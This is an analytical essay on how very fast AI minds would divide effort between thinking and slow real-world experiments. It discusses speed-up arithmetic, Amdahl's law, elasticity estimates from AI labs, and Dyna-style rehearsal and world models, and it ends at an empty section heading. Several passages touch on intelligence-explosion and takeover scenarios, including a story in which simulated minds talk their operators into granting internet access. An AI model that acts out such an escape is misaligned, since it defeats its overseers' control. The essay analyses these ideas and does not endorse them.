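# Planning and acting when thought is cheap and physical feedback is slow

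## What it means for a mind to think fast in a slow world

Planning involves both thinking about what to do and trying things to see what happens. While a cell culture grows, a biologist can sleep, read and draft a few pages, but she can't do ten years of reasoning about the cells. A mind running on computer hardware might be able to, because it could think many times faster than she does while cells, parcels and correspondents took as long as they do now. The sensible division of effort between thinking and trying would then probably shift. Decision theory, economics and computer science are all relevant to how it would shift.

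Most of the older writing on fast minds concerns emulations, hypothetical software copies of a human brain that could run faster or slower than the original. The same questions and the same calculations about delay now apply to language model agents, which are already in daily use. These agents are language models (the systems behind chatbots) that act in repeated steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a laboratory interface.

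### Speed and delay

A process is fast or slow only relative to other processes. Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that if every process in the world sped up equally, nothing would change. The relevant measure here is the number of thoughts a mind can have between one result and the next.

The speed-up factor, s, is how many times faster than a human a mind does the same thinking. A mind with s = 1,000 finishes in one second reasoning that would take a person about 17 minutes. Wall-clock time is the time measured by an ordinary clock in the outside world. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the thinking the mind has done.

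That last definition leaves out how long an experience feels. Philosophers disagree about what felt duration is. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen argues that no known account makes it plausible that felt duration affects how good or bad an experience is for someone. Planning doesn't require settling these questions, since a count of the reasoning done is enough.

The feedback delay is the wall-clock time between an action and the arrival of its result. To convert it into subjective time, multiply by s:

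| Feedback delay | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (a web page loads) | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 5 minutes (a person replies) | 50 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
| 1 day (a parcel comes) | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 30 days (a slow experiment ends) | 10 months | 82 years | 82,000 years |

These are days and years of thinking without breaks. At s = 1,000, waiting one day for a delivery allows 24,000 hours of thinking, which is twelve years of work for a human working 2,000 hours a year.

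A round of feedback is one cycle of starting actions, waiting, and seeing the results before choosing the next actions. If the thinking in a round would take a human H hours and the delay is D hours, a mind that thinks s times as fast as a human finishes the round in H/s + D hours. With eight hours of thought and a one-day delay, a human needs 32 hours per round, and a mind at s = 1,000 needs 24 hours and 29 seconds. That mind thinks a thousand times as fast but completes rounds only a third faster. Raising s to a million would save less than half a minute more per round. The extra speed does allow more thinking in each round, but whether that thinking helps depends on what the mind can work out without new results.

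The best-known description of such a mind is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls it a speed superintelligence, an intellect that can do what a human intellect can do, only faster. His simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a human friend drops a teacup, the emulation can watch the cup sink towards the carpet for "several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Milan (2024) reproduces the passage word for word in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

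The estimate of hours is a little high, though the fall would still seem very slow to the emulation. A cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which is 75 subjective minutes at 10,000 times human speed. To fall for three subjective hours, it would have to drop nearly six metres. Even with that much time to think, the emulation can't catch the cup unless it has a hand nearby that moves fast enough. Ordering a replacement takes it almost no wall-clock time, but if the shop delivers the next day, the new cup arrives 27 subjective years later.

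### Speed, copies and price

People who say that an AI "thinks fast" may mean that a single chain of reasoning finishes quickly, that many copies reason at once, or that reasoning costs very little. An AI can have one of these properties without the others, and s measures only the first.

Suppose a thousand copies of a mind, each at human speed, wait five minutes for the same reply. Together they have 3.5 days of thinking time, as much as one mind at s = 1,000, but no line of reasoning can run longer than five minutes. That limit hardly matters if the problem splits into a thousand separate questions, but it makes the extra copies nearly useless if each step depends on the answer to the previous one.

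In computer science, any computation has a total amount of work and a critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Sandberg uses adding N numbers as an example of work that splits well. One processor needs time proportional to N, while N processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in time proportional to log N. His example of work that doesn't split is calculating the paths of three bodies under each other's gravity, where each position depends on the one just before. Because the steps on a critical path must run in order, finishing them sooner requires a faster processor rather than more processors.

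Bostrom distinguishes a fast mind from a collective superintelligence, which is an intellect made of many smaller ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, suggests that one person at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The estimate for the ten people seems right, but the one for the fast searcher seems a little too high, because pages would still load at the ordinary speed.

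Running a mind faster may not make its thinking any cheaper. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) takes the cost of running a brain emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably across at least a factor of a million above and below the human rate. He reasons that brains are highly parallel, so the same brain model runs faster on more processors. If he is right, an emulation at a thousand times human speed costs a thousand times as much per hour but also gets through a thousand times as much, so the cost of a subjective hour stays the same. The same budget would pay for a thousand emulations at human speed.

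Whether to run a mind faster or make more copies depends on the work. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because one fast mind can coordinate many tasks without having to explain itself to colleagues. He expects short-lived copies to do most of the remaining work. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said his best estimate was that a typical emulation would run at roughly a thousand times human speed. That estimate depends on his other assumptions about an economy of emulations, which nobody can check yet, and it is not a forecast for language models.

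Cheap thought could also be slow. A system that cost almost nothing to run but thought at a tenth of human speed could think about everything, provided it started early enough. Overnight it would complete about an hour of human reasoning. The price of thought therefore determines how much thinking a decision is worth, while serial speed limits how much of it can happen in sequence before a deadline.

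### Bodies, sensors and distances

To a mind running at s = 1,000 in a human-sized body, a half-second arm movement would seem to take more than eight minutes. Hanson proposes a smaller body. Short, stiff limbs settle into place sooner than long ones, roughly in proportion to their length, so the body that feels natural to control shrinks as the mind speeds up. He estimates that a thousandfold emulation would need a body about a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem weaker to it and wind stronger. A creature 1.7 millimetres tall takes about 0.019 seconds to fall its own height, which would feel like 19 seconds at this speed, while a person takes a little over half a second to fall theirs.

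The faster minds run, the closer together they must be to converse. Hanson says that a comfortable meeting in virtual reality requires signals to arrive within a participant's reaction time, and he puts the limit at 15 kilometres for emulations running at a thousand times human speed. The figure follows if human reaction time is a tenth of a second. The emulations would then react in a ten-thousandth of a second, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. The same rule allows 15,000 kilometres at human speed, which is why people can talk on the telephone between continents, and 15 metres at a million times human speed.

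Engineers can't do much to shorten these delays. Signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, by Sandberg's figures, and nothing will travel faster than light. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes about 0.19 seconds in fibre, or three subjective minutes at s = 1,000. Purely digital work has delays too, but they are short, which may make it appealing to a fast mind.

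Sandberg adds two limits that apply to any fast controller, whether or not it resembles a brain. The first is on sensing, because "to fast sensors, the world is dim and noisy." If a camera takes f images a second in light of intensity I, each image gets I/f of energy, so faster sampling leaves less light in each image. Photons also arrive at random, and a count of N photons has a typical error of about the square root of N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons per image is off by about 1 per cent. If the camera runs a thousand times faster, the same pixel collects ten photons and is off by about 32 per cent. The mind can average a thousand of these images, but then it gets one good image at the old rate. Stronger lighting or a more sensitive camera would help, while further computation can only partly make up for the noise.

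The other limit is on acting. Let L be the size of an actuator (a motor, valve or arm), v the speed of the signal through it and f the frequency of the processor that controls it. The signal's round trip takes 2L/v seconds, and a processor at frequency f gets through f cycles each second, so the controller waits 2Lf/v cycles for a response. (The published paper has f in the denominator. That can't be right: the result would come out in seconds squared, and faster processors would wait fewer cycles.)

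For a one-metre arm, a signal at fibre speed and a processor running at one billion cycles per second, the wait is only about ten cycles if the arm responds instantly. Real arms take time to respond, so Sandberg adds a sluggishness term K, the response time per metre of size, which makes the total wait (2/v + K)Lf. If the one-metre arm needs a tenth of a second to respond, the wait rises from ten cycles to a hundred million. Almost all of that delay is in the machinery, and the only way to cut it is to build smaller or quicker machinery, as with Hanson's millimetre body.

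When the physical world sets a fixed deadline, extra speed goes into making a better decision. An airbag controller has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. According to Sandberg, dedicated electronics could do this by the early 1970s, and faster computing since then has mostly made the decision more sophisticated, though better sensors may have contributed more. He also warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones if they rest on very little data. This is a basic problem for a fast mind, because increasing s lets it think more but gives it few additional observations.

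### What a clock rate leaves out

Hardware speeds alone don't tell us s. Neurons fire up to about a hundred times a second and a modern chip ticks about a billion times a second, but it doesn't follow that the chip thinks ten million times faster. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argues against this inference using figures for Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to run language models when he wrote.

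One tick lasts about a nanosecond, which is too short to do anything useful. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes around 30 ticks. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds including overheads, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model of that period had roughly 100 layers with at least two such multiplications in each, and each layer can start only after the previous one finishes. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, and they produce one token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The model therefore writes about 50 tokens a second, one after another, and each takes about 28 million ticks.

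The chip can serve many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so many chains of thought can run in parallel, but each one advances at a pace Erdil calls not too far from human reading speed. This is another case of the difference between speed and copies. His numbers describe older chips and are a poor guide to how fast today's systems run, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

Much larger estimates assume different hardware. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an online essay, estimates a millionfold speed-up, or a subjective year about every thirty seconds, by assuming brain-like circuits that complete a thought in about a thousand clock ticks or fewer. In the discussion under Erdil's post, one commenter argued that a chip with dedicated circuitry for every connection in the network could reach about that speed, but would need some 310,000 times the silicon.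 When someone objected that light would take too long to cross a chip that large, the commenter answered that designers would spread the circuits over thousands of smaller chips. The commenter conceded that nobody would build this soon, because slower shared hardware earns more from the same silicon. The millionfold figure therefore applies to machines that someone might build one day, and can't be inferred from the clock speed of an existing chip.

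The same discussion shows that s varies with the task. One reply estimated that 50 tokens a second is roughly 20 words a second, while a quick human typist manages about one, which makes s about 20 for writing. For multiplying long numbers, s is more like ten billion. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more thinking time than the best humans to play at their level, which puts s below one. A single figure for a whole mind is therefore a simplification, harmless while the task stays fixed but misleading if someone applies a figure from arithmetic to judgement.

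### Stopping the clock

The subjective waits in the table assume that the mind keeps running. A person has to live through the days before a parcel arrives, but an operator can save a software mind's state, shut it down and restart it when the parcel comes. The mind does no thinking while it is off, so its subjective wait is zero whatever the value of s. The product of s and the delay is therefore the most thinking a mind can fit into a wait, though it can do less if the problem is easy.

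Pausing a mind should also take few resources, judging by what emulation would need. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but around the same amount of memory. As a mind slows down, its computing needs therefore fall in proportion, until storage makes up most of what it requires. From Grace's figures on the brain, Hanson estimated that the slowest emulations worth running would go at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with an enormous margin of error either way. A mind running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Pausing it completely would be only a slight further slowdown, and would require only storage.

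Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, describes a hypothetical emulation that archives itself and comes back from time to time to see what has happened. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed could also slow to human speed while talking to a person, which would spare it 33 subjective minutes of waiting for every two-second sentence.

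Pausing has drawbacks. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on renting hardware as on the energy and cooling to run it, so a mind that stops but keeps its machine reserved saves only about half the bill. To save the rest, it has to give the machine to someone else and get it back in time. Pausing also doesn't make the result arrive any sooner in real time, so a mind that discounts later benefits still loses from the delay. A paused mind also can't notice when something goes wrong. If the biologist's culture dies on the second day of a ten-day run, a person or a simpler program has to wake the mind, or the other eight days are lost.

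## Whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments

A fast mind can do little to shorten a single round of feedback, but it can save a lot of time if extra thinking lets it reach its goal in fewer rounds. People have argued for years about how often this is possible in science and technology, and economists have recently tried to measure it with data from AI companies.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

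Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known sceptical argument in late 2008 in The Technium's *Thinkism*, a post on his blog. He was answering people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to transform technology within days. In the scenario he quotes, the AI learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a tiny self-assembling machine. Kelly's word for the assumption behind this, that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone, is "thinkism". His argument has five steps:

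1. The data we have don't settle the hard problems. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything published on the subject and reflecting on it.
2. The missing data must come from experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.
3. Many experiments take a fixed amount of wall-clock time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so experiments on living things take days, months or years.
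4. Simulation doesn't remove the wait. A simulated cell can run fast, but someone has to check the model against real cells, which don't.
5. A mind that thinks instantly will therefore still get its results slowly.

The five steps lead to the conclusion that there will be no instant discoveries. This is weaker than the promise at the top of the post, that readers needn't worry about such a transformation in their lifetimes. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, he hopes significantly, but none of the steps includes an estimate of how much. Suppose that understanding ageing takes experiments lasting a year each. If forty are needed in sequence, Kelly's readers needn't worry, but if a better thinker could manage with four, they probably should. The third step is hard to dispute for any given experiment, but the number of experiments needed depends on how much the thinker learns from each one.

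An early reply, *Think Twice* (2013), gives cases in which only an idea was missing. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything else they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first well-documented flights came in 1783. The example shows that people can overlook an idea for a very long time. But anyone who thinks of a balloon can test the idea in an afternoon, while testing is slow for the problems Kelly describes.

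The same essay cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within about six years. By its rough guess, innovation was three to four times faster than before the war. However, governments were paying for more equipment and more tests as well as more scientists, so we can't infer from the episode what extra thinking would have done by itself.

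### Ways to trade thought for tests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, answer this kind of objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book. They accept part of it. A civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. But they think that a good enough thinker can reduce the waiting in six ways:

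- It can notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, and skip the test.
- It can find a quicker test that is about as reliable.
- It can replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run side by side.
- It can run many tests at once in a single tangled experiment, and spend thought on working out which result came from what.
- It can build equipment that experiments faster. Their example is a bacterium that makes every drug on a list, so that one order to a laboratory replaces dozens.
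- It can take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true.

Skipping a test removes a whole feedback delay, while a faster instrument shortens every later delay but takes time to build. Each method also has limits. Old observations help only if they contain the answer. Many quick tests add up to a reliable one only if their errors are independent, and a thousand tests on mice all share the errors that come from mice being different from people. A device built to work for any of ten guesses costs more than one built for a single known answer, and it fails if all ten guesses are wrong.

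Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping took place in the final two years, after the methods and equipment had improved. This is good evidence that people can reduce a bottleneck by working on it. But the project still took thirteen years, much of it spent developing the better methods. A faster mind would have shortened the design work but done less to speed up building and testing the machines.

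### How much the existing data contain

The first of the six methods is the most ambitious, and the usual example is Einstein. In May 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that their light bent as general relativity predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory went eight years without a test on new data, and that the delay held up no real progress. The delay was actually three and a half years, because Einstein finished the theory in November 1915. Eight years is the gap from 1911, when he first calculated the bending properly, though he got half the right value. The finished theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists gave this less credit because the observations came before the theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares regard that discount as a safeguard against human bias that a careful reasoner wouldn't need.

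On their view, the evidence was sufficient in 1915 and the eclipse was a formality. The 1911 episode partly supports them, because Einstein corrected his error by thinking, before anyone had measured the bending. But it also shows that a very good thinker can be confident of a wrong number. And the observations of Mercury took a long period of careful astronomy.

Judging what thought can do with existing data by general relativity alone also introduces selection bias, because it leaves out Einstein's later failure. He spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, and didn't find one. Physics may also be a favourable field, since a few equations cover a great many cases. The ageing of a cell depends on thousands of particular molecules that evolution could have made otherwise, so it's much less likely that anyone could derive them from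 general principles.

Yudkowsky made the strongest version of the claim earlier, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a binary message. After 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops for ten years. Humanity's best minds study the message and reach two main theories, that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells change by simple rules). When a second picture arrives, its first 128 bits fit the first theory and rule out the leading versions of the second. The third picture forces a major revision of the physics people had inferred, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as predicted.

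The senders are not very intelligent, and they are running our universe as a simulation. Humans persuade them to give them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, send orders to alien laboratories and build tiny machines. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, which makes s about 60 billion.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He says that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The mathematics behind this is sound, but it only sets an upper limit on what can be learned from data. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so n bits can in principle pick out one possibility among 2^n. With four million bits, that limit is far higher than intuition suggests for a blurry film.

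But the limit applies to a reasoner who can weigh every computable hypothesis, which takes unlimited computation. A mind at s = 1,000 falls far short of that. Even a reasoner who considers the right hypothesis may not be able to tell that it's true. At the Earth's surface, relativity's prediction for a falling apple differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which is too little for any webcam to detect. The reasoner would have to prefer relativity for its simplicity or wait for better data.

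Observation matters more in the story's plot than in its moral. A whole planet thought for ten years and couldn't decide between the two theories until it received two minutes of new data. In the final act, the humans learn alien physics from experiments that the aliens had already run, and they use alien laboratories to make things. The story vividly illustrates how much a fast mind could do between observations, but it is fiction, and its author decided how much the message would contain.

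### The limit when the shares are fixed

Suppose that none of the six methods works, so a project needs a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of waiting. Let f be the share of the time that goes on thinking at human speed. If thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

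For a ten-month research project with seven months of thinking and three of waiting, f is 0.7. A mind with s = 10 finishes 2.7 times as fast, and one with s = 1,000 finishes 3.3 times as fast. Faster thinking can't raise the speedup above 3.33, because the three months of waiting remain. A hundredfold speedup would be possible only if thinking took up at least 99 per cent of the original project.

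This is Kelly's argument in numbers, and it's correct if the waiting can't be shortened, which is what the six methods try to do. If better planning halved the waiting in this project to a month and a half, the limit would double to 6.7 times. So the formula gives the limit for people who keep doing the same project in the same way, and the main question is how far a fast mind could change the project.

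### Letting thought replace some experiments

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked this question in economists' terms in October 2024. He suggested talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and which other inputs become the limit once intelligence is plentiful. Economists already measure how easily one input can replace another, using a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ).

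At σ = 0 the inputs can't replace each other at all, and extra thought without extra experiments adds nothing. Above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and enough thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of experiments eventually puts a ceiling on output. The standard formula for output Y from thought T and experiments E, with equal weight on each, is

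Y = (½T^r + ½E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of T × E.) Set both inputs to 1, then hold experiments fixed and multiply thought by 1,000:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the thought | Output with unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

Amdahl's law is the σ = 0.5 case of this formula, with f as the weight on thought. Small differences in σ change the result a great deal. A ceiling on output can also be too high to matter much. In the row for 0.9, the two inputs are complements in the economist's sense, yet a thousandfold increase in one raises output seventeenfold.

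### Estimates from AI research

σ is convenient to measure in AI research because the experiments consist mostly of training and testing models, whose main input is computing power, or compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one firm in one year.

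The method relies on prices. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The easier it is to swap researchers for compute, the more firms should have increased their compute per employee in response. Whitfill and Wu plotted the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute, allowing for constant differences between firms. The slope of the line, σ, was 2.58, which makes thought and compute strong substitutes.

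As the best AI models grow, experiments may have to grow too to tell us anything about them. A second economic model therefore counts experiments near the size of the best current AI model, rather than the total amount of compute. Compute got cheaper, but the largest AI models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This second model estimates σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

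With the first estimate, the equal-weights formula gives about 330 times the output for a thousandfold increase in thought, while with an elasticity of zero it gives no increase. The data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who do no research, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

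The first estimate also varies with the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would make the two inputs complements rather than substitutes. Given its margin of error, though, 0.89 isn't clearly different from 1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings "inconclusive". Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so they are partly judging their own work. The paper also cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. That is far from the one-to-three ratio in the earlier paper, though the two may define research compute differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't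 by itself make the estimates of σ unreliable, unless the true ratio changed over the years.

Cunningham and colleagues propose better ways to measure how well researchers and compute can substitute for each other. A company could give its teams random amounts of researcher time and compute and see what they produce. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are complements.

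Cunningham and colleagues also estimate roughly whether AI progress could keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. By their estimate, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. This works out at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but that the return per point has probably been rising. The calculation covers better thinking as well as faster thinking, so it is only indirect evidence about σ.

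Tadepalli's later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), sets σ at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but for a different kind of substitution. There, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another when AI can do some tasks and only humans can do the rest. Tadepalli explicitly leaves limits on experimental compute out of the model, so we can't use his result, a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulated cases, to judge whether thought can replace experiments.

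### Slow corporations

With data this weak, some people reason from imagined cases instead. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask the reader to compare three AI companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of thought:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
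| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | as at a leading AI company | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI copies as researchers, each fifty times as fast as a human. Most people would expect SlowCorp to get very little done in its week, however many chips it had. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. He then argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should matter at least as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. That implies a speed-up of at least ten times, and his best guess is twenty.

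The argument is useful because anyone who thinks that losing most of their thinking time would be a disaster, but that gaining more would hardly help, needs a reason for the difference. Complementarity between thought and experiments would be one. In the equal-weights formula with σ = 0.5, dividing thought by 50 makes output about 25 times smaller, while multiplying it by 50 doesn't quite double output. The two changes in output are proportionally equal only when σ = 1, so treating them as equal nearly assumes what the argument is meant to show.

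Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection using the example of a wheat field. Cutting its water to a hundredth would ruin the crop, but giving it a hundred times as much wouldn't help much. A company that has balanced its spending between staff and compute might be in the same position. They doubt that the effect is large, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and researchers kept finding good uses for it. But this evidence concerns raw compute. If the limit is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that number grew far less.

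Their other reply is to imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do but have as much compute. To them, our ordinary research company would look like AutomatedCorp. If the aliens argued that they were already close to the point where extra thought stops helping, they'd be wrong, and we have no obvious reason to think the argument is any better when we make it. I think this is a fair reply to someone who simply assumes that humans are at the limit.

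 It has less force against evidence about where the limit is, and the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose would supply some.

### From research to the wider economy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. It predicts the fastest gains in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

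People also have to put new technology to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this is the slow part, because companies and institutions have to change how they work and can only learn how by trying. Hanson thinks faster minds alone would add little to economic growth.

Some figures on past growth suggest the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10 per cent of productivity growth to private research and development, and 50 per cent to capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. But these contributions add together, so a small share doesn't cap the gains from faster research the way a fixed share of waiting time does. If private research sped up tenfold and nothing else changed, its contribution would rise from 10 to 100 per cent of the original growth rate,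 and productivity growth would nearly double.

The gain from faster minds therefore again depends on σ. Under the same simple addition and the equal-weights formula, a thousandfold increase in thought would raise productivity growth by about a tenth if σ is 0.5 and roughly quadruple it if σ is 1.

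## When simulation and prediction can stand in for trials

A fast mind might simulate an experiment instead of running it. To do this, it needs to know the rules by which the system changes (its dynamics) and the system's starting state, and it needs enough computation to work out what follows. Faster thinking speeds up only the computation. Knowledge of the rules and starting state comes mostly from observation, though a good thinker may learn more from the same observations.

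Astronomers can predict eclipses because they know the laws of gravity, have past observations that fix the positions of the Earth and Moon, and can do the arithmetic easily on any computer. Decades before the Moon's shadow crossed Spain on 12 August 2026, they had published its path and its timing to within a minute.

In other cases, physicists know the rules but a simulation can need more computation than they have. A brute-force simulation of n interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, has to keep track of 2^n numbers, so a thousand times as much computing power lets physicists simulate only about ten more particles. Chemists use approximations that need far less computation, but they have to check the approximations against experiments.

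### Learning the rules and rehearsing

An agent that doesn't know the rules can learn them as it goes. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The programs also learn a model of their surroundings and practise in it between real steps.

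A simple version, Dyna-Q, keeps two tables. One holds Q(S, A), the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action A in state S. The other is the model, which holds what happened when the agent last took that action there. Each real step goes as follows:

1. In its current state S, the agent picks an action A, usually the one with the highest Q and occasionally a random one.
2. It takes the action and observes the reward R and the next state S′.
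3. It corrects its estimate by adding α[R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)] to Q(S, A). Here max Q(S′, a) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.
4. It records in the model that A in S led to R and S′.
5. It rehearses n times. Each time it picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the result in the model, and makes the same correction as in step 3.

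Sutton and Andrew Barto tested this in a maze of 47 squares with a reward only at the goal. Their textbook page, which the course worksheet *Planning, Learning & Acting* (2019) reprints, gives the number of trips from start to goal before the agent followed a nearly optimal route, averaged over 30 runs:

| Rehearsals per real step (n) | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | 3 |

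Without rehearsal, the agent learns from its first successful trip only that the last move before the goal was a good one. On later trips it slowly learns which earlier moves are good, working back from the goal, because with each move it corrects its estimate only for the square it is leaving. With rehearsal it learns much faster, because it can correct its estimates for many squares for every real move.

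Five rehearsals per step saved about twenty trips, and increasing that to 50 saved only two more. Rehearsal didn't shorten the first trip, which took every agent about 1,700 steps. Until an agent reaches the goal, every reward in its model is zero, so it learns nothing about where to go by rehearsing.

It also helps to choose what to rehearse. Prioritised sweeping, a later method than Dyna, rehearses first where the estimates are likely to change most. In a larger maze of 3,277 squares, an agent without rehearsal needed 531,000 real steps. Dyna needed only 62,000 but made about six times as many corrections. Prioritised sweeping needed 28,000 steps and made a third as many corrections as Dyna.

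The walls in these mazes stay fixed, so the model is always right about the moves the agent has tried. If someone opened a shortcut later, the agent could not discover it through rehearsal and would have to find it by chance in the real maze.

### World models

A table can have an entry for each of 47 squares but not for every image a camera might produce, so researchers train neural networks to predict what will happen next. Such a network is a world model, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes as an explicit representation of how the world evolves under actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that an agent can train on the predicted experience as if it were real, as Dyna does.

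An agent can also use a world model just before acting. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) does this with language model agents. It trains an agent on expert demonstrations and lets it act, then trains a second language model to predict the next state from the current state and an action, using both the demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. The attempts make this world model more reliable about actions that no expert would take.

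*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses a single model to propose actions and predict the images that would follow them. Reinforcement learning teaches the model when to explore more futures and which alternatives to consider, and the model applies this skill in unfamiliar settings across four environments.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested how far imagined practice can go without any new trials. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from recordings and then practised only inside its own world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and it used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent. The result is impressive for an agent that had never played the actual game, though it doesn't show that the agent can obtain diamonds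 reliably.

The trials had still taken place, because the recordings came from earlier play. Minecraft is also software with fixed rules, so it's easier to learn than most of the physical world. The world model runs at about the pace of the game on a single graphics chip, so an agent has to run many imagined games at once to collect years of practice in a day.

### How much data computation can save

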